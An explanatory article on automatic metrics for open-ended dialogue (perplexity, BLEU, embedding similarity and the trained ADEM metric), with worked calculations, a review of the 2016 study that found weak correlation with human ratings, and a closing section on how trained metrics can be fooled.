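# Perplexity and BLEU as measures of open-ended dialogue quality

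## Perplexity, BLEU and embedding similarity, and why one context has many good replies

Perplexity and BLEU are automatic measures for comparing language models and their output. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written one. Speech recognition researchers devised perplexity in the 1970s, and machine translation researchers devised BLEU in 2002. Researchers later used both to evaluate chatbots.

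Open-ended dialogue is conversation without a set task, such as chat about films or weekend plans. A flight-booking system can be tested on whether it books the right flight, but an open-ended chatbot has no equivalent test. People can rate its replies, and *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (Mnasri, 2019) describes human judging as high in quality but expensive and hard to scale. Developers who change a model therefore often want a score that a computer can calculate without human raters.

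Both measures use a test set of human conversations. Each item has a context (the conversation so far) and a reference reply, which is either what a person actually replied or, in some test sets, a reply written for the test. Most test sets have only one reference reply per context, and an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows why this is a problem. Someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a film. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot might instead reply "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are acceptable, but they have opposite meanings and share no words, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

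In the one-to-many problem, one context has many good replies, which may share neither words nor meaning. Translation has a milder form of this problem. Two good translations of a sentence may differ in wording, but both have to convey what the source sentence means, while a conversational context limits what a reply can say much less.

### Perplexity

A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. To score a model on a recorded human reply, the evaluator feeds in the context and the reply, instead of having the model write its own, and records the probability the model assigned to each token in the reply.

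Suppose a reply has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply, 0.0025, or 1 in 400. Perplexity is the inverse of that probability, 400, with a root that corrects for length. With four tokens it is the fourth root, and 400^(1/4) is about 4.5. In general, for a context *c* and a reply of *N* tokens *r₁* to *r_N*:

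$$\text{PPL} = P(r_1,\dots,r_N \mid c)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(r_i \mid c, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\right)$$

The two forms are equal. Programs use the logarithmic form because the product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate this with a language of three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue",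 because it gives a high probability to the word that appears most often.

Researchers compute held-out perplexity on test replies that the model did not see in training, because a model could otherwise reach a perplexity of 1 by memorizing the test. Generated-text perplexity is the perplexity of a system's own output, which researchers usually compute with a different language model. Below, "perplexity" alone means held-out perplexity.

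To compute perplexity for a whole test set, evaluators add up the log-probabilities of all tokens in all replies, divide by the total number of tokens, and take the exponential of the negated result. This pooled perplexity differs from the average of the replies' perplexities. For example, suppose the test set contains the four-token reply above and a one-token reply to which the model gave a probability of 0.01. Their perplexities are 4.5 and 100, which average about 52, but the pooled perplexity is 40,000^(1/5), or 8.3. Pooling gives long replies more weight and keeps one short, improbable reply from dominating the result. The count *N* normally includes an end marker for each reply, because the model also has to predict when to stop.

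Lalit Bahl, James Baker, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. Jurafsky and Martin, in the historical notes to *N-gram Language Models*, trace the term to the IBM group around Jelinek. Vocabulary size was a poor guide to difficulty, since a task with a large vocabulary can still be easy if the next word is nearly always obvious. Researchers then used perplexity to rank language models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. Taking the previous word into account lowered it to 170, and using the previous two words lowered it to 109.

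Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues wrote in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992) that better prediction led directly to better performance in tasks such as speech recognition, translation and spelling correction. Jurafsky and Martin say that perplexity and performance usually improve together, but that this isn't guaranteed, so developers should confirm any improvement on the real task. Chatbots call for further caution because they have no single right answer to recover. A speech recognizer uses its language model to help recover words that somebody has already said, so a better predictor is more likely to find the right answer.

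### Why perplexities compare only under the same tokenization

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose two models each give the reply "i love the beach in summer" a total log-probability of −12. The first model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, makes each word one token. That gives 6 tokens and a perplexity of e^(12/6), or 7.4. The second model's tokenizer splits "beach" and "summer" in two, which gives 8 tokens and a perplexity of e^(12/8), or 4.5. The models predicted the reply equally well, but the second has a lower perplexity because the same total is averaged over more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin state that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

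The effect is large enough to change rankings. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, scored a set of open models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and then converted every result to the tokenization of Llama 3. If model B cuts the text into *n_B* tokens and the baseline tokenizer cuts it into *n_A*, the corrected value is

$$\text{PPL}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

In the beach example, this correction turns 4.5 back into 7.4. The tokenizer of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, and the correction raised Mixtral's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99. The perplexity of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 4.74 to 4.90. The correction therefore moved Mixtral from clearly ahead of Gemma to slightly behind it.

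A common alternative is to average over a unit that belongs to the text and not to the model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for bits per byte, in which |T| is the number of tokens, |B| the number of bytes, and ℒ the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{bpb} = \frac{|T|}{|B|}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\ln 2}$$

The reply about the beach has 26 bytes, one for each letter and space. Either way of splitting it into tokens gives 12/(26 × ln 2), or 0.67 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) reports perplexity per byte, the exponential of the same average in nats, which would be about 1.6 for this reply.

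Brown and colleagues had a similar aim in 1992, when they scored their model on about six million characters of printed English and reported 1.75 bits per character. They pointed out that predicting characters removes the need for researchers to agree on a vocabulary. The choice of unit also greatly changes the perplexity. Their result corresponds to a perplexity of 3.4 per character, but the text had about a million word tokens, so the same predictions give a perplexity of roughly 1,250 per word.

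Measuring per byte does not remove every problem. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), the creators of Paloma, a benchmark for language models, consider bits per byte an incomplete remedy and would prefer all models to use one fixed vocabulary. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) adds that scripts differ in how many bytes they need for the same content, which biases comparisons between languages. This bias hardly matters when comparing two English chatbots on one English test set, but their perplexities are comparable only if both are averages over the same units of the same text.

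### BLEU

BLEU starts from the reply that the chatbot generated and counts n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n* it has a precision *p_n*, the share of the generated reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a reply that consisted of "the" six times over would get credit for one "the" and not for six. The score combines the precisions for all lengths up to a maximum *M*:

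$$\text{BLEU-}M = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{M} w_n \ln p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g > f\\ e^{\,1-f/g} & \text{if } g \le f\end{cases}$$

The weights *w_n* are normally equal, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, where *g* is the length of the generated reply and *f* is the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. BLEU-4 is the most common version, and dialogue papers often report BLEU-2 as well because replies are short.

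Suppose the context is "Where do you go to relax?" and the reference reply is "i love the beach in summer". One chatbot answers "i hate the beach in summer". Five of its six words are in the reference, as are three of its five word pairs ("the beach", "beach in" and "in summer"). The two replies are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, or about 0.71. But the reply is a bad answer, because people don't usually go to relax in a place they hate. Another chatbot gives a good answer, "mostly my garden with coffee", but its BLEU-2 is 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

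The brevity penalty exists because precision alone would favor very short outputs. A translation system could get a perfect score by outputting only the two words most likely to be correct. In conversation, the penalty can wrongly lower the score of a good short reply. The reply "the beach" answers the question well, and all of its words and word pairs match the reference, but it has two words and the reference has six. The penalty, and therefore the score, is e^(1−6/2), or about 0.14.

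Because BLEU multiplies its precisions together, a zero at any n-gram length makes the whole score zero. Single replies rarely share a run of four words with a reference, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 gives most of them exactly 0, whether they are good or bad. The usual remedy is smoothing, and one common version adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every length above one. For example, "i love my garden with coffee" shares two words and one word pair with the reference but nothing longer, so its unsmoothed BLEU-4 is 0. Smoothing makes the four precisions 2/6, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4, which raises the score to 0.27. The reply gains these points only because it opens with "i love", which doesn't make it a better answer. "Mostly my garden with coffee" has no words in common with the reference, so it still scores 0 under this version of smoothing.

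Some of this trouble comes from using BLEU in a way its inventors did not intend. Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed it in 2002 to score whole translation systems. They added up matches over an entire test set before taking the mean, and they expected several reference translations for each sentence. With several references, each n-gram gets credit up to its highest count in any single reference, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *BLEUBERI*). BLEU reached chatbots in 2011, when Alan Ritter and colleagues treated replying on Twitter as a kind of translation from a message into a response. Dialogue researchers then often scored against the one reply that the corpus contained for each message.

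METEOR and ROUGE-L are well-known metrics related to BLEU. METEOR, also from machine translation, counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches. ROUGE-L, from automatic summarization, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Neither would give much credit to a good reply that says something different from the reference.

### Embedding similarity

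Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings where BLEU compares words. It relies on word embeddings, lists of numbers (vectors) that a program derives from the company each word keeps in a large body of text. Words that occur among similar neighbors get similar vectors, so "film" and "movie" end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

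$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing whole replies is harder than comparing single words, and Liu and colleagues describe three methods. Embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each reply and compares the two means. Greedy matching pairs each word in one reply with the closest word in the other and averages the similarities, then repeats this in the opposite direction and averages the two results. It was first used in work on tutoring software. Vector extrema builds a vector for each reply by taking the most extreme value among its word vectors in each dimension. Very common words tend to have vectors near the origin, so this method gives more weight to informative words.

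Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but an invented example with two shows how the scores work. Let "beach" be (0.9, 0.1), "garden" (0.8, 0.3) and "coffee" (0.1, 0.9), and let the reference be the single word "beach". The reply "garden" has a similarity of 0.97, which is a real improvement on the 0 it would get from BLEU. If the reply is "garden coffee", the score falls to 0.68 with embedding averages, 0.78 with greedy matching and 0.74 with vector extrema. The scores fall because "coffee" is not near "beach", even though it makes the reply more specific and a person might well like the reply better for that.

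Softer matching therefore does not solve the one-to-many problem, because it still compares the reply with a single reference. If the reference declines the invitation to the cinema, a reply that accepts it should score low, even though accepting is also reasonable. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "love" and "hate", also tend to have similar embeddings, so a reply that reverses the meaning of the reference can lose very little of its score. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found weak or no correlation between human ratings and scores of this kind, including both BLEU and the embedding methods.

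If a context has many human replies and the test set recorded one of them at random, the expected cosine is highest for a reply whose vector points in the average direction of all of them. Such a reply is a compromise between answers that may have little to do with one another, and a person may never have given it.

### The floor under perplexity

Perplexity also uses the recorded reply, so the one-to-many problem affects it too. The effect is different, and a short derivation shows what it is.

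For a given context, let *p(r)* be the share of people who would give reply *r*, and let *q(r)* be the probability that the model gives to it. The test set holds a reply drawn from *p*. The average negative log-probability that the model receives is then

$$-\sum_r p(r)\ln q(r) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_r p(r)\ln p(r)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_r p(r)\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the per-reply perplexity. *H(p)* is the entropy of the human replies, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. *D(p‖q)* is the divergence of the model from the humans. It is never negative, because ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, so −*D*, the sum of *p* ln(*q/p*), is at most the sum of *q* minus the sum of *p*, which cannot exceed zero. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly.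 Averaging both terms over all contexts and dividing their sum by the average number of tokens in a reply gives the logarithm of the ordinary per-token perplexity.

The lowest achievable perplexity is above 1 when human replies vary. If ten reasonable replies to a context are equally common, even a perfect model of human conversation would have a perplexity of 10 per reply on that context, because the context doesn't determine which one a particular person gave.

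The floor holds only on average, so a small test set can make a model look better than it is. If speakers in the language of colors pick red, green and blue equally often, the floor is 3. The model that favors red scored 1.89, well below the floor, on "red red red red blue" because the sample happened to contain a lot of red. On a long text with equal numbers of each color, its perplexity would be 5.

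The lowest achievable perplexity for real conversation is unknown, because nobody knows the full distribution of human replies. Brown and colleagues faced the same limit with printed English. Their 1.75 bits per character was an upper bound on its entropy, and they expected others to lower it. A single perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can still improve. When two models share a tokenization and a test set, the entropy term is the same for both and cancels, so the difference between their log-perplexities estimates how much further one diverges from human speakers than the other. The entropy term doesn't cancel across different test sets, and all models get lower perplexities on the set with more predictable conversations.

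### A bland model and a matching model

A numerical example illustrates the contrast with single-reference scores. Suppose that 30% of people respond to some context with "I don't know", a generic reply that fits almost any context and conveys little information, and that ten specific replies account for 7% each. Consider a model that matches these proportions exactly, and a bland one that gives "I don't know" a probability of 90% and each specific reply 1%. We can compare the two models by their perplexity per reply and by how often a reply sampled from each is the one recorded in the test set.

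The matching model has a log-perplexity of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.07, or 2.22, which is a perplexity of 9.2, the lowest any model can reach here. Its reply matches the recorded one 13.9% of the time, either because both are "I don't know" (0.3 × 0.3) or because both are the same specific reply (ten times 0.07 × 0.07). The bland model has a log-perplexity of −0.3 ln 0.9 − 0.7 ln 0.01, or 3.26, and a hit rate of 0.3 × 0.9 plus ten times 0.07 × 0.01. The third row shows the extreme case, a model that only ever outputs "I don't know".

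| Model | Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of each specific reply | Perplexity per reply | Hits on the recorded reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 30% | 7% | 9.2 | 13.9% |
| Bland | 90% | 1% | 25.9 | 27.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | infinite | 30.0% |

Single-reference matching scores the bland model twice as high as the matching model, and it scores the model with one sentence highest. Perplexity reverses this order. The hit rate is the sum of *p(r)q(r)*, which is largest when the model puts all its probability on the most common reply. Perplexity uses the logarithm of *q*, which falls steeply as *q* nears zero. The bland model therefore gains a little on the 30% of occasions when the person said "I don't know" and loses heavily on the other 70%. To do well on perplexity, a model has to keep some probability on everything people might say. It has to give the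 recorded reply a high probability, but it does not have to produce that reply.

Unlike exact matching, BLEU gives partial credit, so the bland model will not have an advantage in every BLEU comparison. The advantage is clearest when the specific replies share few words with one another, as with the beach and the garden.

Perplexity is also limited because it measures a model's probabilities, while a user sees only the one reply that a decoding procedure picks. Sampling draws replies in proportion to their probability. Beam search, a common alternative, looks for the most probable reply. For the matching model that is "I don't know", at 30% against 7% for any other reply, so a model with the lowest possible perplexity would give the dullest answer every time.

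Ko, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Dialogue Responses from a Semantic Latent Space*, describe this effect in trained chatbots. Specific replies are likely as a group, but their probability is spread over so many variants that a generic reply, which has few variants, is the most probable single reply. They blame the training objective, which does not account for the fact that ten specific replies are related, and they trained a model to predict a point in a space of meanings instead. The example above suggests a narrower cause, since the matching model's probabilities are exactly right and the only mistake is choosing the single most probable reply. Real models do not match people exactly, however, so both explanations may hold.

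They decoded a standard model by beam search and by sampling, on conversations written for learners of English. Held-out perplexity is the same for both methods because its calculation doesn't involve decoding, but the human ratings differed a great deal. With sampling, the average rating for informativeness rose from 0.73 to 1.56, and the rating for relevance fell from 1.25 to 0.81. BLEU-1 also rose, from 0.100 to 0.142, so in this case the blander beam-search output scored lower. The brevity penalty may be part of the explanation, as generic replies tend to be short.

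Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their 2016 comparison for related reasons. Perplexity does not score the individual replies a system produces. It also cannot be calculated for retrieval chatbots, which pick a ready-made reply from a collection and need not assign probabilities to words.

A model can also achieve low perplexity without producing good conversation. The matching model outputs "I don't know" 30% of the time because people do. If the test set came from rude or distracted speakers, the model that best predicted their replies would have the lowest perplexity.

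### An early neural chatbot

Chatbot papers began to report perplexity routinely with the first neural systems. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained networks that read a context and predicted the reply one token at a time. On chats from a computer helpdesk, their network reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. On film subtitles, the figures were 17 and 28. Assuming that the models in each pair shared a vocabulary, the neural network was the better predictor both times. The neural networks' scores of 8 and 17 are not directly comparable, because the helpdesk network had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and the subtitle network one of 100,000, and because helpdesk staff, who repeatedly ask which operating system the customer uses, are easier to predict than characters in films.

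Vinyals and Le also had four judges compare the network's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a well-known chatbot of the time. At least three judges preferred the network on 97 questions, preferred CleverBot on 60 and called 20 a tie. The judges failed to agree on the other 23. This is a good result for the network, but it does not test perplexity as a measure of quality, because no two systems had both a perplexity and human ratings. The judges did not rate the n-gram models, and CleverBot had no perplexity because it worked from rules, according to Vinyals and Le, or by looking up what people had said before, according to Mnasri.

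The network's perplexity did not reflect some of its failures. When a user asked what its job was, it said it was a lawyer, and when the user asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. Each answer is likely enough after its own question. The subtitle network learned to predict each sentence from the one before, and a score computed on such pairs does not measure contradictions across a longer conversation. Vinyals and Le wrote that the training objective did not capture what people are trying to achieve when they talk, and that finding a good, quick measure of a conversational model's quality remained an open research problem.

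## The 2016 test of BLEU and embedding similarity on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations

By 2016 many dialogue researchers reported BLEU scores, but hardly anyone had checked whether chatbot replies with higher scores were better. Liu and colleagues had people rate individual replies, scored the same replies with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and three embedding metrics, and measured how closely the scores correlated with the ratings.

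They used two sets of conversations. One came from Twitter and was mostly casual chat. The other, the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, consists of technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, in which people often want help with a particular problem. The researchers took 20 contexts from each set and collected five replies to each context:

- a reply picked at random from elsewhere in the test set
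- a reply retrieved by TF-IDF, a method that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight
- a reply retrieved by the Dual Encoder, a pair of neural networks that estimate how likely a reply is to belong to a context
- a new reply generated by HRED, a neural network that reads the conversation one utterance at a time
- a new reply written by a person

The retrieval systems searched a collection of real human replies. The researchers first removed the recorded reply from this collection so that the systems could not return it.

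Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two who agreed only slightly with the others. For the remaining 23, the median kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) was about 0.55, which indicates moderate agreement. The volunteers did not rate fluency, because people had written four of the five replies to each context.

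The wide range of quality should have made a positive correlation easier to achieve, because a metric only had to give low scores to the random replies.

### How closely the scores followed the ratings

The main results are correlations between the metrics' scores and human ratings of individual replies. Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the metric ranks the replies exactly as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. On Twitter, the coefficient was 0.36 for BLEU-2 and between 0.21 and 0.23 for the embedding metrics. On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. When the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets, so noisy ratings cannot explain the metrics' poor results.

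Even the 0.36 correlation for BLEU-2 was mostly an artifact of how the data was prepared. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, noticed that every utterance in the 2016 data still began with a speaker marker left over from preparing the text for HRED. If a reply and its reference had the same marker and the same first word, BLEU counted a matching word pair. Without the markers, BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter fell to 0.07, and no BLEU or ROUGE correlation was significant. The recalculation did not cover METEOR or the embedding metrics, so their small correlations on Twitter may also be too high.

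| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Twitter, as first published | Twitter, without speaker markers | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | not recalculated | 0.06 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | not recalculated | −0.14 |
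| Greedy matching | 0.21 | not recalculated | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | not recalculated | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | not recalculated | 0.96 |

These figures are imprecise because each dataset had only 100 rated replies. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.36, for example, runs from about 0.17 to 0.52. BLEU-2's lead over the embedding metrics would have been unreliable even without the marker problem. The study could also easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2 on Ubuntu. It shows that the metrics were poor guides to the quality of single replies, but they may still have carried some information.

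BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were close to zero for most replies, and only four replies had a BLEU-4 above one billionth. Their Spearman correlations on Twitter were nevertheless almost as high as BLEU-2's, and smoothing explains why. Suppose a reply shares no run of three or four words with the reference, and smoothing replaces those two zero precisions with a tiny constant ε. If there is no brevity penalty, then

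$$\text{BLEU-4} = (p_1\,p_2\,\varepsilon\,\varepsilon)^{1/4} = \sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{BLEU-2}}$$

BLEU-4 then ranks such replies exactly as BLEU-2 does. The few replies that share a longer run score many orders of magnitude higher. These large differences barely affect Spearman's coefficient, which uses only ranks. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the scores, fell from 0.39 for BLEU-2 to 0.14 for BLEU-4. Liu and colleagues called BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 scaled, noisy versions of BLEU-2 and recommended BLEU-2 to anyone who uses BLEU on dialogue.

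### What the metrics missed and what they rewarded

The reply about the Turing film was reasonable, but BLEU gave it a score of 0. The study gives another example of this kind of error, in which the proposed reply even had the same purpose as the recorded one. Someone on Twitter had asked about a stadium's capacity and received an answer. The recorded reply thanked the other person for the information and wished them a great evening. The proposed reply was "makes sense. thanks!" People rated it highly, but BLEU and all three embedding metrics gave it low scores.

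The opposite error occurred when a reply that people rated poorly got high embedding scores. In the conversation, someone who had never felt more sad thanked the other speaker for their concern. The recorded reply offered to listen and said "youre welcome". The proposed reply was "i know, i'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "i", which appears in both replies, raised the scores, and that "happy" and "welcome" may have similar embeddings.

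The formula for greedy matching shows how common words can have this effect. For a reference *r* and a generated reply *r̂*, the score in one direction is

$$G(r,\hat r)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w\in r}\max_{\hat w\in\hat r}\cos(e_w,e_{\hat w})$$

where *e_w* is the embedding of word *w* and |*r*| is the number of words in the reference. The final score is the average of *G(r, r̂)* and *G(r̂, r)*. Suppose the reference is "i love the beach" and the reply is "i hate the beach". Three of the four words match themselves, with a similarity of 1. If "love" and "hate" have a similarity of 0.6, and neither has a closer match, the score is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The one word that reverses the meaning costs only a tenth of the score.

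Embedding average gives every word equal weight, so a few informative words have little influence in a long reply full of common ones. With vector extrema, if three words have the values 0.2, −0.7 and 0.5 in some dimension, the reply's vector gets −0.7 and the other two words have no effect on that dimension. All three methods also ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical scores. Liu and colleagues concluded that these metrics measure roughly whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

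Two further tests on the Twitter replies covered features that should have little effect on quality. In the first, removing punctuation and very common words such as "the" lowered BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the ratings from 0.36 to 0.20. That drop is hard to interpret because the speaker markers accounted for so much of the original 0.36. The second test compared replies by length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, against 0.042 for replies that differed more, but the human ratings of the two groups hardly differed, at 2.66 and 2.57. BLEU-1 and METEOR showed the same bias, while the difference for embedding average was not significant.

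The study also compared whole systems by their average embedding scores. On Ubuntu, HRED had an embedding average of 0.580, and a simpler neural generator, an LSTM language model, had 0.130. On Twitter the two were nearly level, at 0.599 and 0.593, and greedy matching gave both 0.439. The margins of error on Ubuntu were only 0.003, so the difference there was highly significant and would probably appear again on other conversations. However, the embedding metrics had no significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu, and nobody rated the LSTM's replies. HRED may well have been better, but the embedding scores alone could not establish that.

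The 2016 study did not test perplexity. A larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021), tested 23 metrics on ten sets of human ratings but left out perplexity because the researchers had no access to the models that had produced the replies. The 2016 results are therefore evidence against BLEU and simple embedding metrics, but they do not show whether perplexity would have done better. After the 2016 study, Google researchers presented their Meena chatbot as evidence that it does.

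### Whether averaging rescues BLEU

BLEU's inventors designed it for whole test sets, and critics of the 2016 study argued that scoring single replies was an unfair test. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, point out that correlations with human judgement are low for single sentences in machine translation too. They cite a 2004 translation study that found BLEU unreliable on test sets of fewer than 600 sentences. When translation researchers compare whole systems by their average scores, the best metrics reach correlations above 0.95. Gao and colleagues also cite dialogue data with several references per context, in which the correlation rose from 0.1 for single replies to nearly 0.5 for groups of 100.

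Averaging a metric's scores over many replies helps if its errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. It does not help with errors that shift the scores of most of a system's replies in the same direction. For example, if a chatbot usually gives much shorter replies than people do, BLEU will underrate it however large the test set is.

System-level results for dialogue have been mixed. Lowe and colleagues compared average scores for four sources of replies: TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people. The Pearson correlation with average human ratings was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. Neither correlation was close to significant, and four data points are too few to support their conclusion that word-overlap metrics were "completely deficient" for dialogue.

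Yeh and colleagues' results differ sharply between datasets. On one set of conversations about interesting facts, BLEU-4's Spearman correlation rose from 0.30 when scoring single replies to 0.90 when scoring whole systems, though the dataset included very few systems. On 40,000 rated replies to Twitter messages, the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.05. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found no word-overlap metric with a strong positive correlation with human assessments. The objection that the 2016 study did not test BLEU in its intended use is therefore correct, but later tests in that use have not shown BLEU to be reliable for conversation.

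The systems of 2016 were also much weaker than today's, which may have made BLEU look better than it would now. Yeh and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics did fairly well on replies from simple neural networks and worse on replies from stronger systems. They suggest that low overlap with the reference can identify replies made up of irrelevant words. Once most replies are relevant, overlap with one reference does little to distinguish good replies from mediocre ones. The pattern was not perfectly consistent, since BLEU-4's correlation was only 0.09 on one dataset with simple systems and 0.18 on one with stronger systems.

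### ADEM, a metric trained on human ratings

Liu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to evaluate replies from human ratings, though they said this might be no easier than building a good chatbot. Lowe and colleagues tried it the following year. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave each of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts one overall rating from 1 to 5. The replies came from TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people. In earlier trials, the workers had often disagreed about how informative a reply was, and their ratings for staying on topic had largely duplicated the overall rating.

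On this larger dataset, BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of only 0.04 with the ratings. This agrees with the corrected figure for the 2016 data and is more precise because it comes from about forty times as many replies.

The new metric, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), uses a neural network to turn the context, the reference and the chatbot's reply into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**. It then computes

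$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top}M\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top}N\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first term is large if the reply suits the context, and the second if the reply resembles the reference. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts the matrices *M* and *N* to minimize the squared difference between scores and human ratings. The network that produces the vectors had already learned to predict the next utterance in a conversation, so training on the ratings only had to fit *M* and *N*.

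On 616 replies to contexts outside the training data, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.37 for a version that compared the reply only with the context and 0.35 for one that compared it only with the reference. People rated 237 of these replies 4 or 5. When scores were converted to the human scale, BLEU-2 and ROUGE both scored 146 of the 237 below 2, and ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4.

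ADEM did much worse on new chatbots, where a metric is most useful. When the researchers left one source's replies out of training and tested ADEM only on those replies, the average correlation was 0.15, and for the Dual Encoder it was 0.03. Some of the drop occurs because replies from a single source vary less in quality, but a developer choosing between versions of one chatbot faces the same difficulty.

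In a retrospective for the website ML Retrospectives, Lowe disclosed that the team had also tried ADEM on the Twitter and Ubuntu ratings from 2016 and found no correlation between its scores and the ratings. The paper had not mentioned this, and Lowe wrote that the result should have been a warning. A student had also tested ADEM on 84 handmade replies, and it gave short replies the same average score, 3.5, whether they were relevant or not. Lowe thought ADEM failed to generalize because the dataset was small and the replies people had written for it tended to be short. Lowe did not blame the workers, because the team had paid them poorly and given them no incentive to write more. The paper won an award, but Lowe knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a chatbot.

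Yeh and colleagues confirmed that ADEM worked poorly on new data. For single replies, its Spearman correlation was lower than BLEU-4's on all six datasets that had references. It was 0.12 on the Twitter dataset, which was the closest to ADEM's training data, and between −0.09 and 0.07 on the other five.

### Fooling trained metrics

Trained metrics have another weakness, which correlations on ordinary replies do not show. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran the trained metric ADEM on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM's average score for these replies was 2.75, and most scores were within 0.34 of that. When the researchers replaced each reply with a copy of the context, the average rose to 3.03. Reversing the words in each reply left the average at 2.75. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the human reply in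 87% of contexts.

Part of the problem is that ADEM's score is a linear function of the reply's vector once the context and reference are fixed. Moving the vector in some direction therefore always raises the score, whatever the reply means. A reply whose vector lies between those of two good replies also can't score lower than both, even if it is nonsense. Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 tweets for the reply with the highest ADEM score in each context. These replies averaged 3.93, but people gave 250 of the top-scoring replies an average rating of 1.9.

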